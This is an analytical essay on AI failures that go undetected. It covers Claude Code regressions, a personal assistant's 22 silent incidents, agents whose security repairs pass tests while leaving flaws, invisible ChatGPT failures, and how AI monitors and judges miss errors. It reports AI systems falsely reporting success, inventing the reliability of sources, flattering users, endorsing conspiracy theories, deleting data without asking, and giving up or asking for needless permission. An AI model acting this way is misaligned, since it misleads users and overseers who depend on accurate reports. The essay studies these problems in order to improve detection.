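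Anthropic's privacy rules limit how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they also meant that the engineers could not freely read the bad answers, while the users who saw them did not know how the system worked. User reports with specific examples gave the engineers answers to examine. On September 9, five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic told users in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, about two faults it had already fixed and thanked them for "detailed community reports".

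Vague complaints are poor evidence, but they were the first evidence available. Pandey and Singh admitted a failure to their catalogue only if its source was verifiable and its mechanism fully explained, and they excluded general complaints such as "the model got worse". The rule is sensible for a catalogue of mechanisms, but it left their category for failures in the model's own behaviour empty. They suspect that silent failures are under-reported everywhere because so few organisations can detect them. A support team that applied the same rule in early August would have dismissed complaints that were correct.

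### Detection in 2026

The promised improvements were tested within months. In late January 2026, someone outside the company who ran a daily benchmark of Claude Code reported a decline. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that a fault had entered the program on January 26 and that the team had removed it on January 28, as soon as they found it. It is doubtful that the benchmark detected this fault, because it ran only 50 tasks once a day. A co-creator of SWE-bench, the programming test the benchmark drew on, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If Claude normally solves 60% of tasks and the runs are independent, the daily score typically varies by chance by about 7 percentage points with 50 tasks, compared with 1.3 points with 300 tasks run five times.

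A longer episode followed in spring. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the program around the model:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, in order to reduce long delays. It told users about the change, but many found the results worse, and it restored the old default on April 7.
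- From March 26 a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. The program was meant to clear it once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other changes to the prompt, this made Claude's code worse.

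The reasoning bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers then needed more than a week to find the cause. They struggled to reproduce the bug, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of their sessions. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, along with the related code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. The evidence was therefore in the code before release, and a more capable reviewer could have found the bug from it.

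The word limits had also shown no harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

| Fault or change | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 |
| Stray tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 |
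| Faulty token search | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 9 or 10 |
| Claude Code fault | January 26, 2026 | January 28, 2026 | 2 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Word limits | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |

The table doesn't show a clear improvement, because these times include repair as well as detection and Anthropic knew from the start about its decision to change the default. A better sign is that Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers running the models were unaffected, which it could not do in August 2025. But the new failures arose in a different part of the product, Anthropic's evaluations again did not reproduce them at first, and the company again credited users with leading it to the causes.

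Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed over 6,800 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had declined since February, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. By her count, the number of times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. A customer with that many logs can measure a decline that a single conversation would not show, but finding the cause is harder from outside. In reply to her analysis, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, said that a February change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen without altering the reasoning itself.

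Relying on users' reports also causes problems when the company is slow to confirm them. Fortune (2026) found users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response that spring, several of whom had cancelled their subscriptions.

To a user, a fault can also look the same as a deliberate restriction. Anthropic said in both postmortems that it does not degrade its models on purpose. However, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how the company secretly limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models for the first two days after the model's launch in June 2026. The limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. An Anthropic representative, Edwin Arbus, later called the secrecy a mistake, and restricted requests now produce a visible message. The hidden limits were not a failure by the definition used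 here, because the system did what Anthropic intended, but users could not know that.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Companies rarely publish enough postmortems to compare. Wu wrote one for every silent failure found in a single personal assistant over eight weeks in spring 2026. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and sends its owner digests and answers through messaging apps. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 "governance checks", which compare its settings and behaviour with its developers' written rules. To qualify, an incident had to reach the live system and persist while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu sorted the 22 qualifying incidents by how the error escaped notice.

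| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from the one used for development | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled the monitoring script for a week |
| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| An error message gets lost or loses its content | 5 | The owner received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", because three programs in turn had dropped the cause, an exhausted quota |
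| The system turns bad input into a false report | 4 | The assistant reported an invented crisis at Hugging Face |
| Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

The shortest silence lasted 13 hours. The assistant had saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. It had no indication that the system treated text in that file as a signal to reply with a bare acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another program removed these acknowledgements before delivery, so the owner got an empty reply to every message. In the 60-day case, macOS was denying the backup job access to an external disk. It was also denying the diagnostic tools access, so they returned nothing, and the diagnostic program recorded this as normal.

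Several ordinary decisions combined to make a language model turn error codes into news of an invented crisis at Hugging Face. The nightly job summarised about 290 notes in batches and then looked for themes across the summaries. The summarising step printed its error messages on the same channel as its summaries, and the job's script stored both.

Wu distinguishes the trigger of such an incident from the flaw that spreads it and the gap that conceals it. Here the trigger was a malformed character in one note. Cleaning up such characters would have prevented this digest, but the next error of any kind could have spread the same way. The most important repair was a single instruction that sends error messages to a separate channel. Searching the stored summaries for "HTTP Error" would also have revealed the problem, so an automated check could have used the same evidence that was available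 to the owner.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output, often because they had a vague sense that a digest looked shallow or noticed that one had not arrived. The tests found almost none, partly because the study covered only silent incidents, and a fault that a test caught never became one. The study therefore cannot show that the 4,286 tests were useless, but it does show that the system could pass all of them while failing for weeks. For months, 67 governance checks also reported success without running any code, because the program meant to run them looked for their code under the wrong name.

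Wu then audited the governance checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks had prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the failure involved something nobody had thought to check. Wu judged that the system, with the checks added afterwards, would block a repeat of 13 of the incidents, or 87%. Checks of this kind therefore mostly protect against failures that people have already found. The 87% is an estimate that gives credit for partial protection, but the difference would still be large under a somewhat stricter count.

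The system's developers, Wu and an AI assistant, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. Wu also warns that the owner may be unusually attentive. If so, reading would find a smaller share of failures elsewhere.

### Automating the reader

A program that reads the output every day might detect these faults even better than a person reading it. Wu built such a program and described it in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (October 2026). It applies five fixed rules, each based on a past incident, to find signs such as error codes in a digest or the same filler sentence repeated. If a rule matches, a language model judges the text and must quote the words that support its verdict. The program discards any quotation that does not appear in the text.

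In tests the rules caught all six known examples of false reports, as expected, since Wu had built the rules from those incidents. They raised no false alarms on four sound texts, but they caught none of four new kinds of false report, including an invented conference acceptance. Such an acceptance contains no error code or odd phrase, and only someone who checks with the conference or knows what the owner submitted can tell that it is false.

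Even an ideal reader of this type would miss most of the failures. Of 24 incidents, Wu judged that it could fully catch three and partly catch five. The other 16 left no text for it to read. A person looking at the output found a larger share, 70%, because a person also notices what is missing. The owner noticed when an expected daily analysis did not appear, whereas the program examined only texts that existed.

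Wu set the rules for judging the live trial before looking at its results. The program raised no alarms in the trial's 12 days. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was zero divided by zero, so Wu reported it as undefined rather than perfect. The program still raised no alarms through early October, even though there were errors to detect. On August 18, the owner noticed two false labels in a nightly text, where the assistant had overstated or made up the reliability of its sources. Wu added a sixth rule for such labels the same day.

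The new observer also produced ten silent failures of its own during the study. In one, it read only the beginning of a long document and reported that the document was cut off there. In another, the switch meant to turn on its alarms was not connected to the program. People found all ten, mostly by auditing the code or tracing the data, and none through the observer's normal operation.

Later audits found other checks that passed when they should have failed. One reported that a log was intact even if someone had deleted all of it. An alarm meant to detect the loss of all language models searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, and its test passed because the test supplied the phrase. Wu now breaks things on purpose to see whether a new check reacts.

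In late September, a fault was discovered that had caused two jobs to save notes containing only a fragment of a command instead of the intended content. Over about five months, the jobs saved 327 such notes and reported success each time. The fault must have begun around late April, within the eight weeks of the June study, which could not include it because nobody had found it yet. The study's range of 13 hours to 60 days therefore covers only failures detected by June, and this one lasted longer than any of them.

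### Flawed repairs that pass the tests

A wider study examined every output from a fixed set of tasks, so it did not depend on one owner noticing the failures. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that let a language model work through a job in several steps. They obtained 1,030 usable runs and confirmed 170 silent failures.

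The study counted code as a failure only if it was valid and passed the available functional tests but still contained a security weakness. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input, which would let an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests still passed because they used only harmless inputs.

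To find such cases, Bai and colleagues ran a free security scanner and a risk score of their own over the code that had passed. These flagged 252 results, and a researcher reviewed each by hand and rejected 82 as false alarms. A second researcher independently judged 35 cases, and their agreement was 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody reviewed the unflagged code, so the count omits any weaknesses that both tools missed.

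The 170 failures make up 16.5% of the runs, but this is not a general failure rate for AI agents. All the tasks concerned security and used Python, the researchers chose many of them to explore patterns they had already seen, and every framework ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The figure also excludes every other kind of wrong result. It is not evidence for or against Wu's findings on how long failures last or who notices them, because these failures never reached a user.

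Several frameworks in the study assign one copy of the model to review another's work, and in the confirmed cases the reviewer rarely flagged the weakness. Often the initial plan had omitted the security requirement, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the result matched the plan. The scanner looks for dangerous patterns regardless of the plan, so it could flag some weaknesses that the reviewer had approved.

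## Chatbot conversations in which users do not complain

Companies that run chatbots depend heavily on users' reactions to detect failures, because few tools can check the advice, summaries and explanations that people ask for. In code, by contrast, a security scanner can find a dangerous pattern whether or not anyone complains. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) counted 62,557 failures in 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They estimated that in 79% of these failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

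### How AI models labelled the conversations

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave anonymous users free access to ChatGPT, mainly running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in return for permission to publish the conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof started with the 478,498 conversations in English. They removed those in which the model refused immediately and those labeled in WildChat as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest.

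Checking a single conversation can take a person hours of research, for instance when the user wants help with complex code, so Potts and Sudhof had AI models do the labelling. It had two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the conversation and tagged its turns with signals. Fifty of the signals concern the chatbot, such as ignoring an instruction without saying so, and 13 concern the user, such as expressing frustration.
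2. A model then received only a short report of those tags, which noted where the three taggers agreed. From this it decided whether the conversation contained a failure, whether the failure was visible, invisible or mixed, and which of eight patterns it fitted.

Opus 4.6 made the final decisions. To measure how consistent such decisions are, Potts and Sudhof had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label the same 10,000 conversations. They report raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

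| What the labelling model read | Failure type: agreement | Failure type: kappa | Pattern: agreement | Pattern: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of signals only | 94% | 0.84 | 94% | 0.81 |
| Conversation only | 86% | 0.62 | 84% | 0.52 |
| Both | 91% | 0.77 | 90% | 0.68 |

Potts and Sudhof chose the first method because it gave the highest agreement. But two labellers who read the same summary tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. If all three taggers overlook a mistake in a calculation, the summary will omit it, and both labellers will conclude that the conversation went well. The kappa of 0.62 is probably a better measure of how much two models agree when each judges the conversation independently. None of these figures measures how often the user would have agreed.

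In the final labels, 49,368 (79%) of the 62,557 failures are invisible, 7,632 (12%) are visible and 5,557 (9%) are mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for complaints, corrections and negative sentiment would catch only 12%. Mixed cases presumably contain some overt sign too, so the monitor should catch somewhat more than that, up to a maximum of 21%.

A real monitor would fall short of that maximum because it would miss some of the signs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could find the user messages that contained feedback in 108 hand-labelled conversations. With the paper's improved prompt, the model found 36% of these messages, and 61% of those it marked did contain feedback. A company's monitor with the same detection rate would catch 7 or 8% of the failing conversations (0.21 × 0.36). This estimate is pessimistic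 because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and the feedback included rephrased requests, which are harder to spot than open complaints.

### The eight patterns

Potts and Sudhof identified their patterns by reading conversations, including 100 that each of them reviewed by hand. A conversation can fit more than one pattern.

| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false as if it were certain, and the user accepts it |
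| Silent mismatch | The chatbot answers a different request from the one the user meant, plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection with the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same answer |
| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging the change |
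| Walkaway | The conversation ends with the user's need unmet, and the user never mentions it |
| Partial recovery | The user or the chatbot spots a problem and corrects only part of it |
| Mystery failure | The user did not get what they wanted, and no other pattern explains why |

The most common failure of this kind is the walkaway, in which the user leaves without a solution and does not say so. Suppose someone asks why a printer will not connect, gets five general tips and writes nothing more. The conversation is a walkaway if none of the tips worked and a success if one did, but the log is the same in both cases. The labelling model has to judge whether the tips were good enough from a log that does not show whether the printer connected.

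It is also very common for a chatbot's response not to match the request and for the user not to complain. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked for 75 words of directions for a teacher leading the first meeting of a school's "professional learning community". The chatbot exceeded the word limit and gave generic steps, such as welcoming everyone and starting with an icebreaker. Opus 4.6 judged that the chatbot should first have asked about the grade level, the subject and the group's focus. Anyone can verify the excess length by counting the words, but it is harder to say whether not asking was a failure, because the user may have wanted a generic list.

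One conversation about murders contains a confidence trap. The user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the chatbot named Baltimore. When questioned further, it gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago, then named Chicago as the city with the most. It never mentioned that this undermined its first answer. The user never objected, but asked about Chicago specifically and then repeated the question about the highest total, apparently to check an answer they doubted.

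### What an invisible failure is

A failure is called "invisible" here if the user does not complain, whether or not they could have detected it. Some of these users saw the mistake and left, some could have found it by checking, and some had no means of finding it. The failure was unobservable only for the last group. Monitoring for complaints does not distinguish these groups from one another or from satisfied users.

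In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message and never replied to the chatbot's answer, so the conversation could hardly contain a complaint about it. Among longer conversations, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. If nearly all of the 13,189 visible and mixed failures that Potts and Sudhof count occurred in longer conversations, then those conversations also contain about 13,200 invisible failures. The other 36,200 or so, 73% of all invisible failures, would come from single-message conversations. This suggests that single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, contrary to what Potts and Sudhof conclude from the 50% figure.

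The 50% figure is therefore more informative, because it concerns people who wrote again and still gave no overt sign of a problem. But it depends on what counts as a sign. Liu and colleagues, who count a rephrased request or a question about missing information as negative feedback, found such feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Explicit corrections are much rarer. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that earlier work on WildChat found them in only a minority of turns.

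### Users who notice and say nothing

Researchers can find out what users noticed by asking them. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. It tested whether software could recognise that dissatisfaction from the user's next message.

Each detector's score is its average precision, which is roughly the share of marked messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Marking messages at random would score 17.8%, and the best detector scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1, given no examples, scored 25.9% from the user's message alone and 20.3% from the chatbot's answer alone. Users' messages therefore contain limited evidence of dissatisfaction.

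A user's dissatisfaction sometimes shows in how a message differs from the one before. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for an Apple Watch shop, received one and replied "SHORTER". That could be an ordinary next request, but the user had marked the answer as dissatisfying. One detector's score rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it also received the user's previous message. The dataset is small, though, and includes only people who wrote again after a bad answer. It leaves out users who noticed a problem and left, who are probably harder to detect.

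Users also differ in how readily they object. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort users of a larger WildChat release into four levels of skill with AI. Partly because they attempted harder tasks, the most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But only 22.1% of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled.

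Multiplying these figures gives a less dramatic difference in invisible failures, with about 21 per 100 conversations for the least skilled users and about 14 for the most skilled. The groups differ more in visible failures, with about 3 per 100 conversations for the least skilled users and about 38 for the most skilled. The result is also partly circular. The labelling model treated repeated refinement of an answer as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill, so users who object when something goes wrong were more likely to count as skilled. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visibility after they controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but this does not remove the circularity.

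The kind of task probably matters too. In an earlier version of *Invisible Failures*, software development was the only one of the ten most common subjects in which visible failures were strikingly over-represented. A programmer can run the code and paste the error message into the chat, but someone who asks for a summary of a book they haven't read has no comparable way to check the answer.

### How far the figures depend on the labelling

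In that earlier version, Sonnet 4.5 applied a simpler scheme with 28 signals, and the invisible share was 78%, almost the same as the later 79%. The frequencies of the individual patterns changed much more. Drift was the most common pattern in the earlier version, which described the walkaway as not especially prevalent, but the walkaway was the most common in the later one. Potts and Sudhof examined 117 mystery failures in the earlier version, while the later scheme found only 10 in 100,000 conversations.

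The choice of model affected the results, but less than the scheme. When Opus 4.6 applied the earlier scheme, its pattern counts were similar to Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5.2 assigned fewer signals and so left many more failures unexplained.

The invisible share is probably stable because a model can easily detect whether a user complained. Whether an answer met the user's need is much harder to assess, and the stable share is no evidence that the models assessed it correctly. Satisfied users rarely complain, so a good answer that the labelling model wrongly counts as a failure will usually be counted as an invisible one, which can inflate the share. If a fifth of the 62,557 failures were false alarms of this kind, the true invisible share would be 74%. Missed failures would make the measured share too low, since a model is most likely to overlook a failure when nobody objects to it.

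One widely copied prompt may distort the sample too. Potts and Sudhof labelled 26,958 conversations for the study of users' skill, and 4,335 of them used variants of a single template for writing instructions to Midjourney, an image generator. The results often did not match what the user had specified. All 4,335 date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of the labelled conversations up to then. Potts and Sudhof left them out of most of the skill analysis. The two exclusions described for the 100,000 conversations would not have removed conversations like these, so many of the failures there may come from people pasting in the same text.

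### The same questions put to newer models

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 write new answers for 2,000 single-message conversations from their sample. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible.

The fall in failures is large, but little can be concluded from the persistence of invisible ones, because the users wrote their messages in 2023 or 2024 and never read the new answers, so they could not object. Almost any failure in such an experiment will count as invisible, however obvious it would be to a reader. Potts and Sudhof restricted the experiment to single messages for a sensible reason: they did not trust a simulated user's replies. But the experiment therefore cannot show how people react to newer models,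 and it also leaves out the harder tasks people now bring to chatbots.

The baseline of 41.7% is not comparable with the 63% for all conversations, since longer conversations have more opportunities to go wrong. It looks low even for single-message conversations, because the 36,200 invisible failures estimated above would mean that about 57% of those in the main sample failed. Either the 2,000 conversations were unusually easy or the labelling gave different results on them.

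The labelling may also have missed more failures in the rerun. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that it may have worked on WildChat partly because the labelling models were much more capable than the chatbots they judged. The labelling models had no such advantage in the rerun, where Opus 4.6 was among the models that wrote the answers. If a labelling model found nearly all of GPT-4's failures but only half of those made by equally capable models, a true failure rate of 18% would appear as 9%. The improvement on 41.7% would still be large, but about 24 percentage points instead of 33.

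A forecast in the earlier version gives another reason for caution. Opus 4.6 examined 1,038 conversations labelled as failures and judged that in 94% of them the problem would probably or definitely persist in a much more capable model, for example because models would keep giving an answer when they should ask a question. In the rerun, over three quarters of the failures disappeared. The samples differ, and a habit can persist while causing fewer failures. Still, either the forecast was far too pessimistic or the labelling of the new answers missed many failures.

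### Searching for conversations that turn sour

OpenAI uses users' reactions in a different way: to decide which conversations deserve a closer look. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method for finding kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. It relies on reasoning models, which she calls AI judges, and proceeds as follows:

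1. The judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood worsened.
2. For each such conversation, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. It describes the problem, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7.
3. Models group the findings to reveal recurring problems.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

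In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro (a small program that automates a task) to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request could mean deleting cells in particular columns or deleting whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported, annoyed, that it had deleted all their data. The judge concluded that ChatGPT should have asked first or chosen a method that the user could undo.

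Before the user ran the macro, a reviewer would have seen working code that followed one reasonable reading of an unclear request. A careful programmer could have spotted the risk, but the user's second message made the failure clear. If the user had given up on ChatGPT instead of returning to the same conversation, the judges would have found no change in the user's mood.

A user's bad mood sometimes leads a judge to a problem that the user did not complain about. One clearly distressed user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging another person for a gift card. The distress drew attention to the conversation, and the judge then recognised a possible romance scam. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, since a cheerful scammer would not have triggered the search.

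Searching only the conversations that turn sour is more efficient if violations are twice as common there, but it can still miss most violations. OpenAI doesn't report the underlying violation rate or the share of conversations that turn sour, so any calculation has to assume them. Suppose that 5% of conversations turn sour, and that 2% of these and 1% of all others contain a violation. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 sour ones and 950 others would contain a violation. A flawless search of the sour conversations would find about 10% of the total.

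That may be enough for Sheahan's purpose, because OpenAI needs only a few clear examples to discover a new kind of failure. If a fault affects thousands of people and annoys one in ten of them, the judges should come across it. The method is much less suited to estimating how common a failure is, because the estimate would also depend on how annoying the failure is.

### What stronger judges add

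Sheahan also tested the judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. The more capable judges gave severity ratings closer to the experts' and had higher F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Sheahan attributes the higher scores to better recall, and concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, was not capable enough for this kind of audit.

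The test set contained more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. If a judge detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, 94% of its alarms are correct when half the conversations contain failures, but only 14% are correct when 1% do. The experts' labels also limit the test, because a judge gets no credit for finding an error that the experts missed.

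As a further check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 using conversations alone. They found differences that OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone and fewer untrue statements. This shows that the method can find real differences between models, but the check can't measure how many unknown problems the judges overlooked.

### Failures that leave the user content

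Sheahan's method cannot start from a conversation in which the user stays happy, as many users did when an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flattering. Approval can even indicate a failure. Liu and colleagues found that people on LMSYS, a site for comparing models, often praised a model to encourage it in a harmful task. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average on both LMSYS and WildChat.

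An Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments on the user's behalf or take over decisions the user would normally make. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

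Conversations with potential for harm do not always cause it, and some of these users may have received good advice. But Sharma and colleagues also describe about 50 cases in which people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, so a search for worsening moods would find little in their messages.

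In another group of about 50, users sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted, and then often regretted it. Some later told Claude so, which would give OpenAI's judges evidence of the failure. The Decoder reports that approval ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions in this way, but not when they had adopted false beliefs.

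Sharma and colleagues could find users who were content and believed what Claude told them because they defined the harms in advance and had a model rate every conversation for those harms, rather than starting from the user's mood. This approach requires someone to think of the harm first, a limitation that Sheahan's method is meant to avoid. To find actual harm, Sharma and colleagues also had to rely on what users wrote in the same conversation, so they would miss a person who regretted a message a week later and told a friend instead of Claude. A company could reach some of these people by asking them later how things turned out. That would not help with users who still believe what Claude told them, because someone has to check the belief against evidence from outside the conversation to recognise the failure.

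## Sepsis predictions whose errors appear late or never

The diagnosis that hospital staff eventually record can mislead people about whether a model was right, although a hospital may seem an easier place to find out than a chat log. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals, is an example. The diagnosis may come days after the model's prediction, and it depends on the same clinicians the model is supposed to help. If they miss a case, the record may never show it.

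### The score and the alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis resembles many other illnesses, and no single test can confirm it. Researchers therefore define it by combinations of signs, such as a suspected infection and a failing organ.

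Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's record and turns the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The program recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. The items include antibiotics already given, so the score can rise because clinicians have begun to treat the patient.

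### The 2021 validation

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis and missed 1,709, a recall of 33%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, so only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not already received timely antibiotics, and an alert was most likely to help those patients.

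Recall depends on the threshold, so researchers also report a measure that doesn't, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

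The two sides had used different ground truth. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but he objected to counting only the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, and only from the time they recognised it. Under this definition, a model is not penalised for failing to flag cases that clinicians also missed.

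Any hospital could have found the model's low recall by comparing alerts with its own records. But many hospitals adopt such tools without testing them locally, and the model had been available for about three years when the Michigan results appeared.

### Predictions made after clinicians had acted

A correct alert is of little use if the clinician has already started treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much of the model's accuracy came from such alerts. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They dated clinicians' suspicion of sepsis from the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (blood lactate rises when organs get too little oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal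 criteria for sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians' first relevant order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the stays involved sepsis, so an alert in the last row gave staff almost no information. Kamran and colleagues compare the model to someone looking over the clinicians' shoulders.

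Part of the decline occurs because early predictions are based on less data. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when treatment began and 79 when the criteria were met. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Clinicians may also order lactate for reasons other than suspected sepsis, and lactate was the first relevant order in nearly half of the sepsis cases. The last row may therefore leave out some alerts that arrived before anyone suspected sepsis.

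Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients. One such study, by Cull and colleagues, reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after an alert was introduced. However, the study relied on billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis may find milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients recorded as having sepsis die. If staff then also record 50 mild cases, one of them fatal, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even if the alert prevented no deaths.

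### The second version

These results concern the first version, which more than 100 health care organisations still used in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by the same month in 2025. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Its developers stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition based on suspected infection and organ damage.

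The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested locally tuned copies of it at four health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians' first relevant order, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

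False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria within their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers recall there to 42% (0.6 × 0.7).

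The measured accuracy also depends on what counts as sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States without showing its scores to clinicians. They then judged the scores for 198,494 visits by each of three standard definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
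|---|---|---|---|
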